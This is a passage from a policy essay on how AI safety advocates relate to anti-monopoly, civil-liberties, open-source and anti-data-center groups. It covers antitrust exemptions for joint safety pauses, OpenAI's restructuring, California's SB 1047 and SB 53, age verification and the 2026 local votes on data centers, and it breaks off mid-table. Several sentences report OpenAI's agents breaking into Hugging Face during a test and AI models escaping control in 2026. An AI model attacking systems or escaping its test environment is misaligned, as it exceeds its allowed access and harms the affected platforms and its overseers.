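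Their audiences overlap too. The Action Network petition *No AI money in politics* says that bosses force AI on their employees and that local politicians sign secrecy agreements and allow data centers "without our consent." Guardrails Action, which campaigns for AI rules and against the industry's political spending, polled more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio with the firm Data for Progress. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* reports that about 85% were concerned about AI companies and executives spending money to influence the midterms, and about three in five agreed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival. The first result helps Guardrails Action's campaign, and the phrase "could eventually" makes the second statement easy to agree with. But many people concerned about the industry's power evidently don't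 find the fear of extinction absurd.

### More competitors or fewer?

Anti-monopoly groups rely on antitrust law, which forbids cartels and limits what dominant companies can do to rivals. Bloomberg's *Big Tech's Call for Light Touch on AI Falls Flat With Enforcers* (2024) describes regulators' concern that promising AI start-ups depended on a few giants for money and computing power. Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest backer, had invested in the French developer Mistral and had hired most of the staff of Inflection, another AI start-up. Google and Amazon had invested in Anthropic. The head of Britain's competition authority called this an "interconnected web."

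The usual remedies are to break up dominant companies, help new ones compete, or put some of the technology under public control. Any of these could reduce corporate power, but their effects on catastrophic risk vary.

| Remedy | Effect on corporate power | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Break up leading developers | Each company has less | Smaller budgets, but more companies racing |
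| Make cloud companies sell their stakes in developers | Weakens the giants' hold on AI | Possibly slower growth, if developers lose cheap capital |
| Public control | Moves decisions from executives to officials | Depends on whether the government also wants to race |
| Liability for harm | Makes large companies pay for damage | A reason for caution |
| Licences for frontier developers | May protect companies that can afford them | A regulator can stop a dangerous model |
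| Agreements among developers to slow down | Gives them joint control of the market | More time for testing |

Suppose a court split each of three leading developers in two. No executive would have as much influence over public life as before, but a company that delayed a release for six weeks of tests could lose customers to five rivals instead of two. Inspectors would also have twice as many companies to watch. But the smaller companies might be unable to pay for the largest training runs, which would reduce the risk, so it's hard to predict whether the split would make anyone safer.

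Licensing and mandatory testing raise the opposite problem. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the government require tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that only rich, established companies could comply with such rules.

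The accusation has some basis, because the cost of tests, like the cost of copyright licences, would burden a start-up far more than a leading developer. A threshold like the one in the FRONTIER Act protects start-ups, but it doesn't protect a medium-sized challenger about to cross it, the kind of company anti-monopoly groups most want to encourage. The government could instead pay for the tests and charge each developer a share of its revenue.

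### Should rivals be allowed to agree to slow down?

Suppose two developers each discover that their newest model can escape its test environment and that fixing the problem will take three months. If only one delays its release, the other may take its customers. Both might wait if they could agree to, but the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce.

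Courts judge many agreements under the "rule of reason," weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. They treat others, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se," whatever the justification. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, warns that a joint pause would be illegal per se if a court considered it a restriction on output. Under a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous abilities would pause work on it and notify the other developers, who would pause work on similar models until the problem was fixed. Lawfare finds that the legal risk varies with how firmly the companies commit themselves.

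Schiff and Banks's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would remove much of this risk. The bill, by a California Democrat and an Indiana Republican, would let companies share information about dangers such as AI-assisted weapons, theft of models by hostile countries, and AI that evades human control. It would also let them agree to delay or limit training, testing or release. They would first have to send the Justice Department written notice of the danger and the planned restriction, but wouldn't need permission. If sued, they would have to prove they had acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce the danger.

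In September, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Amodei called for a slower pace and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," The Indian Express reported in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

One argument for an exemption is that legal uncertainty discourages developers from collaborating. Just Security, another legal publication, reports that employees of leading developers privately name their lawyers' fear of antitrust law as a central reason they don't collaborate more. The problem may be worse at start-ups, which can spend less on legal review. The government also withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. A 2014 policy statement allows companies to share technical information about cyberattacks, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*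 notes that it doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing legal protections, including one for joint research, are only partial.

Supporters can add that competition has no value after a catastrophe. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and competition, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*. On this view, a court should accept a joint delay even without a new law, but a cautious company might not want to test that in court.

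Opponents of Big Tech's power start by questioning the companies' motives. Andrew Ferguson, the Trump-appointed chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning it would protect established companies from challengers. His predecessor Lina Khan, a leading critic of Big Tech, argued that existing laws were enough to deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety.

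Companies that share a safety standard can also agree not to exceed it. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined European carmakers about a billion dollars because, while working together on cleaner engines, they agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers could do the same with safety tests. They could also choose a standard that suits their own models. aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a threshold influences whether its competitors' models pass.

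Schiff and Banks's bill doesn't fully answer these worries. It would keep the notices secret, so a start-up or a customer might never learn that the largest developers had agreed to delay a product. Its ban on using the exemption to fix prices, divide markets or organise boycotts applies only to information sharing, not to agreements on delay. The requirement to act almost entirely for safety would still rule out most abuses, but it could be enforced only if someone discovered them.

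OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and needed no waiver for such talks. His statement is good evidence that companies don't need the waiver Amodei requested for conversations. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would need one for a binding agreement to stop training. The case for an exemption is strongest for that kind of agreement, though companies would also be most tempted to abuse it.

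The government could avoid the antitrust problem by ordering each company to stop, because companies that obey a regulator haven't made an agreement with each other. The original FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary that power. Without it, the FTC and the Justice Department could announce that they will judge good-faith safety work under the rule of reason, as Lawfare suggests, though this wouldn't bind courts in private lawsuits. If Congress does write an exemption, critics of Big Tech would have less to fear if the Justice Department had to approve each delay, make its existence public and let it expire after, say, 90 days.

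AI safety advocates could also describe their aim differently. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns on technology and competition policy, thinks the companies trapped themselves by talking about slowing down, because competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. They could instead have proposed to develop safety procedures together, with slower releases as a consequence.

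### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

The two groups found it much easier to work together against OpenAI's plan to remove its business from nonprofit control. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later created a company, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money. In December 2024, it announced that it would turn the company into a public benefit corporation, which is allowed to balance profit against a stated mission. The nonprofit would have received shares but lost control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could challenge the plan.

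Public Citizen had been urging California's attorney general to act since early 2024. The San Francisco Foundation helped organise a coalition of dozens of California nonprofits, foundations and labor groups. These groups worried mostly that assets meant for the public would go to investors, and they wanted a truly independent charity to receive the assets' full value. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and others published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, that asked both attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control. They feared that a company answering to shareholders would be less careful with dangerous technology. Encode also filed a brief supporting Elon Musk's attempt to block the plan in court.

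One side worried mainly about the charity's money and the other about control of advanced AI, but both could ask the same two attorneys general to stop the transaction. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and in October the attorneys general allowed a revised plan on several conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and received about 26% of its shares. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' returns. The foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release.

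This settlement gave AI safety advocates some unusually strong powers on paper. Those powers may prove weaker in practice, because nearly all of the foundation's first directors also sat on the company's board and so had to supervise themselves. The settlement also didn't stop OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face nine months later, though that happened during a test, not after a release. Anti-monopoly groups got less, since investors' profits were no longer capped and Microsoft kept a stake of roughly 27%.

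The campaign depended on an unusual opportunity, because OpenAI needed two attorneys general not to object, and they already had the legal power to demand changes. Developers that began as ordinary companies have no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect.

### Whose money is acceptable?

Demand Progress and Guardrails Action both campaign against the AI industry's political spending, but they differ on whether money from Anthropic is part of the problem. Demand Progress's adviser reluctantly accepts super PAC money that supports regulation. The group runs AI Money Watch, an online tracker of spending by the industry network Leading the Future (Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry's*). It also brought together more than 130 groups to oppose the Great American AI Act, which would freeze state laws (Orlando Advocate's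 *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*). Public First Action, which Anthropic funds, also opposes freezing state laws without adequate federal safeguards, so it and Demand Progress can help each other without sharing a donor.

Anthropic's money is a weaker counterweight than it looks. Anthropic (2026) says that both of its $20 million gifts are for public education and policy work and that Public First Action can't use them to influence elections. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* suggests that the group may be "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger." That slightly overstates the point, because Anthropic's money for education lets the group spend more of its other money on elections. Gage reports that Amodei and some Anthropic researchers have also given directly to the network's super PACs. But when Transformer's *AI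 safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised Public First Action's secrecy, the group had disclosed no donor except Anthropic, so outsiders couldn't tell who was paying for the election work.

Guardrails Action wants politicians to see AI money as a liability. Its director, Shaunna Thomas, warned that candidates should seek the industry's support "at their own peril." In its three-state poll, about three-quarters of voters said they would be less likely to support a candidate funded by super PACs backed by AI companies or their executives. The question did not exclude companies that favour regulation.

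But Thomas doesn't refuse all money earned from AI. She is also one of the two organisers of Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that takes donations from technology workers and unions. Seven OpenAI employees gave to it, including a research engineer who contributed $200,000, according to Omni's *Anställda på Open AI gav pengar till motståndsgrupp*, which relays a report in Wired. It is reasonable to distinguish an employee's money from an AI company's, since the engineer doesn't control OpenAI's policy and was giving to a group that opposed the super PAC of OpenAI's president. But voters may not notice the difference, especially when a donor's wealth comes from shares in an AI company. Guardrails Alliance also supported Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, in the same congressional primary as the Anthropic-funded network, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking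 on Big Tech's $100M war chest* (2026).

Other critics differ on which political money they object to. Warren Gunnels, an aide to Bernie Sanders, wants to ban super PACs, but Sanders asked AI executives to stop paying to defeat candidates who support "serious guardrails" (Common Dreams' *'F\*ck the Consultants'*). The Action Network petition asks politicians to refuse only Leading the Future's money. Greg Casar goes further and wants Democrats to reject money from all AI billionaires, presumably including Anthropic's founders.

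Public pressure can affect donors. According to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in September that Leading the Future had become a distraction and that he and his wife had no plans to give more. Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, attributes this to pressure from technology workers. She writes that Brockman "pulled" a $25 million donation, but in his message he describes that sum as money the couple had already given.

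AI safety groups that accept Anthropic's money will have trouble joining a campaign whose message is that such money corrupts politics. They will also face more suspicion when they agree with Anthropic. If one supports an antitrust exemption, critics of Big Tech will assume it is doing Anthropic a favour, even if it has good reasons of its own. A group could reduce this suspicion by naming all its donors and publicly opposing Anthropic when they disagree, for example by insisting that the Justice Department approve any agreement to slow down.

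## When do civil-liberties and open-source groups oppose AI safety rules?

Civil-liberties and open-source groups usually oppose AI safety rules that require anyone to monitor users, or that hold developers responsible for what users do later. They usually support rules that make AI companies disclose what they are doing. Like anti-monopoly groups, they distrust the largest technology companies, but many also distrust the government agencies that AI safety advocates want to give new powers to.

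### Why can't a developer recall an open model?

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. Most leading companies keep their best models' weights on their own servers, so they can block a user, add a safeguard or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. If somebody later discovers that the model can help make nerve gas, the developer can take the file off its website, but it can't delete the copies people already have or see what they are doing with them.

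Users can also train their copies further, or fine-tune them, which may remove safeguards. Fine-tuning takes very little data. OpenAI has said that its models' behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the California bill. Leaked figures, which may be unreliable, put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. Yet the bill would have held the original developer responsible for a fine-tuned copy until the fine-tuning used 3 × 10²⁵ computing operations, nearly a third of the amount that would have brought a new model under the bill. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety under all fine-tuning below that limit.

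In an August 2024 letter, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) objected to this kind of responsibility. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a research group, and Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share models. They pointed out that the maker of a word processor can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison works for many misuses of AI, but a sufficiently capable model might teach a terrorist to make a weapon, whereas a word processor doesn't give a kidnapper any expertise.

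The three organisations also argued that open models are good for competition and research. A start-up or university that can't afford to train its own model can build on a downloaded one, and outside researchers can examine it without asking a company for access. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) warned that a few large companies already dominated an increasingly closed market, and that the bill would make this worse and leave AI "less safe."

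AI safety advocates can accept most of this for today's ordinary models and still worry about the most dangerous ones. When outsiders find a flaw in open-source software, its developers publish a fix and users install it. But someone using a model to plan an attack has no reason to install a fix that makes the model refuse. Advocates therefore want the tests done before release, while the developer can still prevent such misuse. If a model failed the tests, its developer might have to keep the weights private.

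The two sides might agree more easily if they asked how much a model adds to the harm people can already do. A group of experts that later advised California recommended this test, which it called "marginal risk." An open model adds little risk if it repeats what a search engine would find, but a lot if it can guide a novice through each step of making a virus.

### The fight over SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing power to train, larger than any that existed at the time.

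Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill would also have required outside audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and it included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

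The bill's supporters included AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the California council of the Service Employees International Union, and more than 120 Hollywood figures who signed a statement. OpenAI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) and the main business associations opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in Congress. They formed a blocking coalition with Mozilla, but its members had different fears. Andreessen Horowitz thought the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in AI, while Mozilla thought it would strengthen companies that were already too powerful.

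OpenAI's opposition is some evidence against Mozilla's theory that the bill would protect companies like OpenAI. But a large company may fight a law that costs it money even if the law would hurt its smaller rivals more.

The shutdown requirement particularly alarmed open-source developers, who thought they would have to be able to switch off copies of their models on other people's computers. In June, the committee limited the requirement to copies the developer controlled and assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch."

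Wiener made larger changes in August after talks with companies, academics and open-source developers, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments removed a proposed state agency for frontier models and the threat of prosecution for perjury. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would become responsible for the new version.

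These concessions won over few of the bill's critics. Anthropic had said in July that it could support the bill with changes, such as holding companies responsible for catastrophes they caused instead of enforcing rules before any harm occurred, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). Wiener accepted some of its requests. Mozilla still objected that the state could keep regulating models of a given size after they had proved harmless. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but saw "substantial problems."

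The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry before the veto. Newsom wrote that the bill could create "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Taken literally, these reasons support a law that covers more developers, including many more of the open-source projects that had opposed SB 1047.

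### Why did SB 53 succeed?

Newsom then asked a group of experts for recommendations. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the group's report, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing power | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers earning over $500 million a year |
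| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | Every year | None, but large developers must describe their use of outside assessors |
| Misuse by other people | Developers must take steps to prevent it | No liability |
| Checks on customers who rent computing power | Yes | No |
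| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The fines show how much weaker SB 53 is than SB 1047 would have been. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $50 million for a first violation involving a model that took $500 million of computing power to train, but only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million.

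The result differed because Governor Newsom changed his position, not because more legislators were won over. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8, almost the same as for SB 1047. In his veto, Newsom had emphasised that SB 1047 ignored smaller models, but SB 53 ignores them too, and it exempts developers with modest revenue from most of its duties. Business groups made almost the same argument against SB 53 as Newsom had against SB 1047, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model.

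Newsom probably found SB 53 easier to sign because it mainly requires disclosure and follows advice he had requested. Anthropic also supported the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reproduces a letter in which the company praised it for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. The committee also lists the California Federation of Labor Unions and Common Sense Media as supporters, though neither was on its list for SB 1047 in June 2024. Labor support alone can't have been decisive, because the service employees' union had backed both bills.

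It's hard to tell how much the new allies helped and how much the weaker text did, since Anthropic joined partly because the text was weaker. To reduce opposition, Wiener also removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, lowered the top fine from $10 million, and dropped whistleblower protection for contractors. Technology companies fought the bill less loudly than SB 1047, but Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that they were still "quietly pushing back."

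Open-source developers had much less to fear from SB 53 than from SB 1047. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, SB 53 "does not impose downstream liability," meaning responsibility for what others do with a model. The committee's September 2025 lists show Mozilla and Hugging Face neither supporting nor opposing it. Oakland Privacy, a local group that campaigns against surveillance, had asked for changes to SB 1047 but supported SB 53. AI safety advocates only needed the open-source groups not to campaign against the bill.

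Advocates have since recovered part of what they gave up. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a framework for independent audits of AI systems.

### Monitoring, speech and secrecy

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group with more than 30,000 donors and members, took a "support if amended" position on SB 1047, but the change it wanted would have left little of the bill except the public computing cluster. In its March 2024 letter, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2024) agreed that developers should assess the risks of their systems but objected to punishing them criminally for wrong predictions. It also complained that the bill left terms such as "unsafe behavior" undefined and drew attention away from harms people already suffer.

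The letter's main privacy objection was to the rules for companies that rent out computing power. These companies would have had to record a customer's identity, payment method and internet addresses, keep the records for seven years and give them to the state on request. They would also have needed a way to shut down the customer's model. AI safety advocates want such rules because a government can't inspect a dangerous training run it doesn't know about. EFF feared that the state could use the rules to control models with legal purposes.

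The rules would have applied only to customers using enough computing power to train a model the bill covered, which would cost over $100 million, so a student renting a few chips would have kept her privacy. But a later legislature could lower the threshold. Sponsors could reassure privacy groups by writing a high threshold into the law and requiring a court order before officials see a customer's records or shut down a model.

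EFF also quoted an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A phishing email, which tricks people into visiting a malicious website, may look exactly like an ordinary business email. A model can reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, so a rule against helping with phishing would restrict a lot of harmless speech. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because detailed instructions for making a virus more infectious are dangerous in themselves.

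Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, went further in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, arguing that the bill might violate the constitutional right to free speech because code is a form of expression. A federal judge in California accepted a similar argument in 1996, ruling in a case EFF supported that encryption source code was protected speech. But a court might treat model weights differently, because programmers read source code to understand one another's ideas and nobody reads billions of weights that way.

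Secrecy raises a different problem for civil-liberties groups, because SB 53 gives the state information that the public can't demand. Incident reports, whistleblowers' complaints and companies' assessments of the risks from internal use are exempt from public-records law. From 2027, officials must publish yearly summaries of the incidents and complaints without naming the companies, so a journalist won't be able to tell from them whether one developer caused every incident. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the law gives Californians little protection against a dangerous federal AI program.

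### Who has to prove their age?

Child-safety and privacy groups often support the same AI laws, but they disagree over age verification. SB 53's supporters included the child-safety groups Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction and the privacy groups Oakland Privacy and the Public Interest Privacy Center. They could all support it because it concerns what developers must disclose and doesn't require anyone to identify users.

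Safety advocates and civil-liberties groups find it harder to agree on chatbot laws with special rules for children. Suppose one million of a chatbot's 10 million users are under 18. To find them, the company has to check the nine million adults too. If it asks for identity documents, it can connect people's names to their conversations about health, sexuality or politics, and a thief or a government might then obtain both. But if it only asks for a date of birth, a 12-year-old can lie and avoid the law's time limits and parental controls.

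A company may also have trouble obeying both groups' laws. According to Keith, Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, complained at a December 2026 panel that some rules require age verification while restricting the personal information companies would need for it. The conflict he describes is real, though his members would benefit from fewer state laws.

Child-safety groups gained a legal advantage in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify their visitors' ages. The American Civil Liberties Union had helped represent the challengers. The ruling doesn't settle whether laws can require age checks for chatbots, because most of what a chatbot writes is legal for children to read.

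Legislators can avoid some of the conflict over age checks by writing protections that apply to users of all ages. Requiring chatbots to direct any suicidal user to a crisis line, for example, doesn't require checking anyone's age. For rules meant only for children, such as a daily time limit, a parent could set the age on the child's phone, and the phone could send the chatbot only a signal that the user is a minor. A teenager could get around this by borrowing an adult's phone, so some child-safety groups would probably still want checks of identity documents.

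AI safety advocates have little reason to take a side in this dispute. Age checks do nothing to stop a developer from losing control of a model, and a frontier AI bill that included them could lose the support of privacy groups.

### After the incidents of 2026

Civil-liberties groups have been most useful to AI safety advocates in defending state laws. From December 2025 on, EPIC opposed each federal attempt to preempt such laws. When the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026 to declare that federal rules override conflicting state laws like Colorado's AI Act, EPIC objected that the commission had no authority to do so, according to Broadband Breakfast. EPIC had earlier criticized the White House's legislative framework in terms an AI safety group could have used, calling it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems."

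EPIC did not turn against government oversight after AI models escaped that summer. At the December panel, its director, Alan Butler, questioned whether federal agencies had enough expertise and coordination to oversee AI, but he thought a more unified federal structure could help with risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. He also said voters increasingly connect AI with surveillance and data centers.

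Both sides of the open-weights dispute can cite the July attack on Hugging Face, which signed the 2024 letter. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during a test, so a ban on open models would not have prevented it. But OpenAI could shut its agents down, whereas no developer could have shut down equally capable agents that a stranger was running on downloaded weights.

The next proposals for preventing such attacks could easily divide privacy groups from AI safety advocates. EPIC would probably support a federal bill that made developers report every escape and let inspectors examine their test environments, because companies would be the ones under scrutiny. It would probably oppose a federal bill that made developers verify the identity of everyone who asks a model about computer security and store the conversations for the police, even if both bills had the same purpose.

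## Does opposition to data centers help AI safety?

On September 23, 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents, to oppose a billion-dollar data center reportedly meant for Meta. The March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office, the largest AI safety protest in American history, drew only about 200 people, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*.

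Data centers hold the computers that train AI models and run them for customers, so AI safety advocates who want to slow development have an interest in campaigns against data centers. But most residents who oppose a data center only want to keep it out of their town, and a company that one town turns away can apply to another.

### What residents object to

Electricity bills are probably the strongest complaint. A typical AI data center uses as much power as 100,000 households, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill to Pause Data Center Growth* (2026), and utilities sometimes charge all their customers for the upgrades it needs. Water is a weaker complaint, although almost two-thirds of the speakers in Howell mentioned it. Understanding AI points out that data centers don't use much water compared with factories or farms.

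Residents also object to noise, the loss of farmland, and air pollution. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from Elon Musk's xAI facility. Others resent the companies' tax breaks and secrecy about their plans. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports that Angela Huffman of Farm Action, who helped organise the opposition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, raised concerns about incentives and the lack of public input but said she doesn't oppose AI in general. In a March 2026 Gallup poll, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data center near their home. International Business Times' *AI Data Center Backlash Grows as Philadelphia Protesters Demand Moratorium* (2026) reports that more people objected to a nearby data center than to a nearby nuclear power plant.

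Opponents often start at a zoning hearing, because a company may need the local government to reclassify farmland before it can build. If officials agree, residents can collect signatures to reverse the decision by referendum, amend the city's charter or recall the officials. Petitions can fail on technical grounds. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the forms lacked legal descriptions of the land, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

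### The votes of November 2026

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and 40 went against the industry, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Voters there declined to add an extra review for industrial projects but didn't approve a data center, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. Other trackers count up to 47 measures nationwide, probably because they disagree about what to include.

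The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) claims that all ten states voted for bans, but many of the measures were milder. Some paused approvals for a limited period, such as 180 days, or gave residents a vote on large projects. One of the strictest, in Kansas, imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

Ohio held about half of the votes. Reports put its total at either 18 or 21, and both numbers are right, because 18 communities voted on 21 issues. Wilmington alone had four. Neither number includes the recalls of officials in Piqua and Urbana. The results in WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) divide as follows:

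| What Ohio voters decided | Issues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To ban all data centers or those above a certain size | 11 | Trenton banned sites over 25 megawatts, with 80% in favour |
| To reverse a rezoning | 4 | Wilmington reversed all four, each with at least 79% |
| To require a zoning review or public vote | 3 | Grove City will vote on very large projects (54.6%) |
| To set conditions for tax incentives and limit noise | 1 | Perry will make companies post a bond to back their promises (87%) |
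| To reject a proposal that favoured data centers | 2 | Ashville rejected an agreement with a developer (82%) |

The 11 bans won about 73% of the vote on average, while the three measures requiring a review or public vote each got 60% or less. The communities differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the stronger measures didn't put voters off.

Conserve Ohio, which helped draft many of the local bans, wants a statewide vote in 2027 on banning data centers over 25 megawatts. It had about 150,000 signatures by mid-November and will probably need more than 459,000, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026).

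### The campaign for a national moratorium

On June 11, 2026, more than 500 groups sent Congress a letter asking it to stop the approval and construction of new data centers until it had passed adequate regulations. The environmental group Food & Water Watch organised the letter, and Greenpeace USA and Friends of the Earth signed it. The letter put energy, pollution, water and prices first, then added lost jobs and economic concentration, according to Common Dreams' *Alarmed by 'Rapid, Largely Unregulated Rise' of AI Data Centers* (2026).

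Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data center construction in December 2025 and proposed a bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in March. The bill would indefinitely stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers above 20 megawatts. To lift the freeze, Congress would have to pass laws that protect the environment and electricity customers, but also privacy, working families and "the future of humanity," according to Mother Jones' *Bernie Sanders and AOC are pushing a moratorium on data center construction* (2026).

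These conditions make the bill more useful to AI safety advocates than an ordinary building ban, because companies that want to build would have a reason to help pass an AI law. But Congress would judge whether it had met its own conditions, so a later majority could pass a weak law and lift the freeze. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) objects from the left that blocking construction is a shortcut and won't create democratic oversight of how AI develops.

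The idea of a national moratorium on data centers gained support after the elections. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri urged fellow Republicans to act on one before they lost their majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that leading and incoming House Democrats made a similar call on November 17. Trump would probably veto such a bill, since he has said communities that reject data centers will become "backwards and poor."

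States may move sooner. New York adopted a one-year moratorium in the summer. Otchere (2026), in *The data center backlash that's uniting America*, took this as a sign of how fast the movement was growing. Texas governor-elect Gina Hinojosa wants an immediate moratorium, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Ohio governor-elect Amy Acton proposed a "conditional" moratorium, which a Conserve Ohio organiser dismissed as "political doublespeak" for staying open to business.

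### Does blocking a site reduce computing power?

A ban doesn't always stop the project that provoked it. National Law Review notes that state law often protects projects with final approval. Trenton's ban blocks a plan to annex land for a 1,000-megawatt Amazon data center but leaves the future of a 250-megawatt one already under construction uncertain, according to WVXU's *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026). In Urbana, a real estate company sued over earlier restrictions before residents voted for a ban. The company has offered the city $50 million to settle and allow the project, and the city could owe more than $100 million if it keeps fighting the lawsuit, according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026).

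Estimates of the overall effect vary widely. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects. Those projects total 2.3 gigawatts, about 6% of the 38 gigawatts the industry expected to open by 2027. But the tracking service Data Center Watch found that local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Its count includes projects that met opposition without a formal ban, which may explain much of the gap. Neither figure accounts for companies that later built the same capacity elsewhere.

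To see how much that matters, suppose a country expects to have 100 gigawatts of data centers by a certain date, and its capacity doubles every year. Local campaigns then block 10 gigawatts.

| What happens to the blocked capacity | Delay in reaching 100 gigawatts |
|---|---|
| Companies build none of it elsewhere | About 8 weeks |
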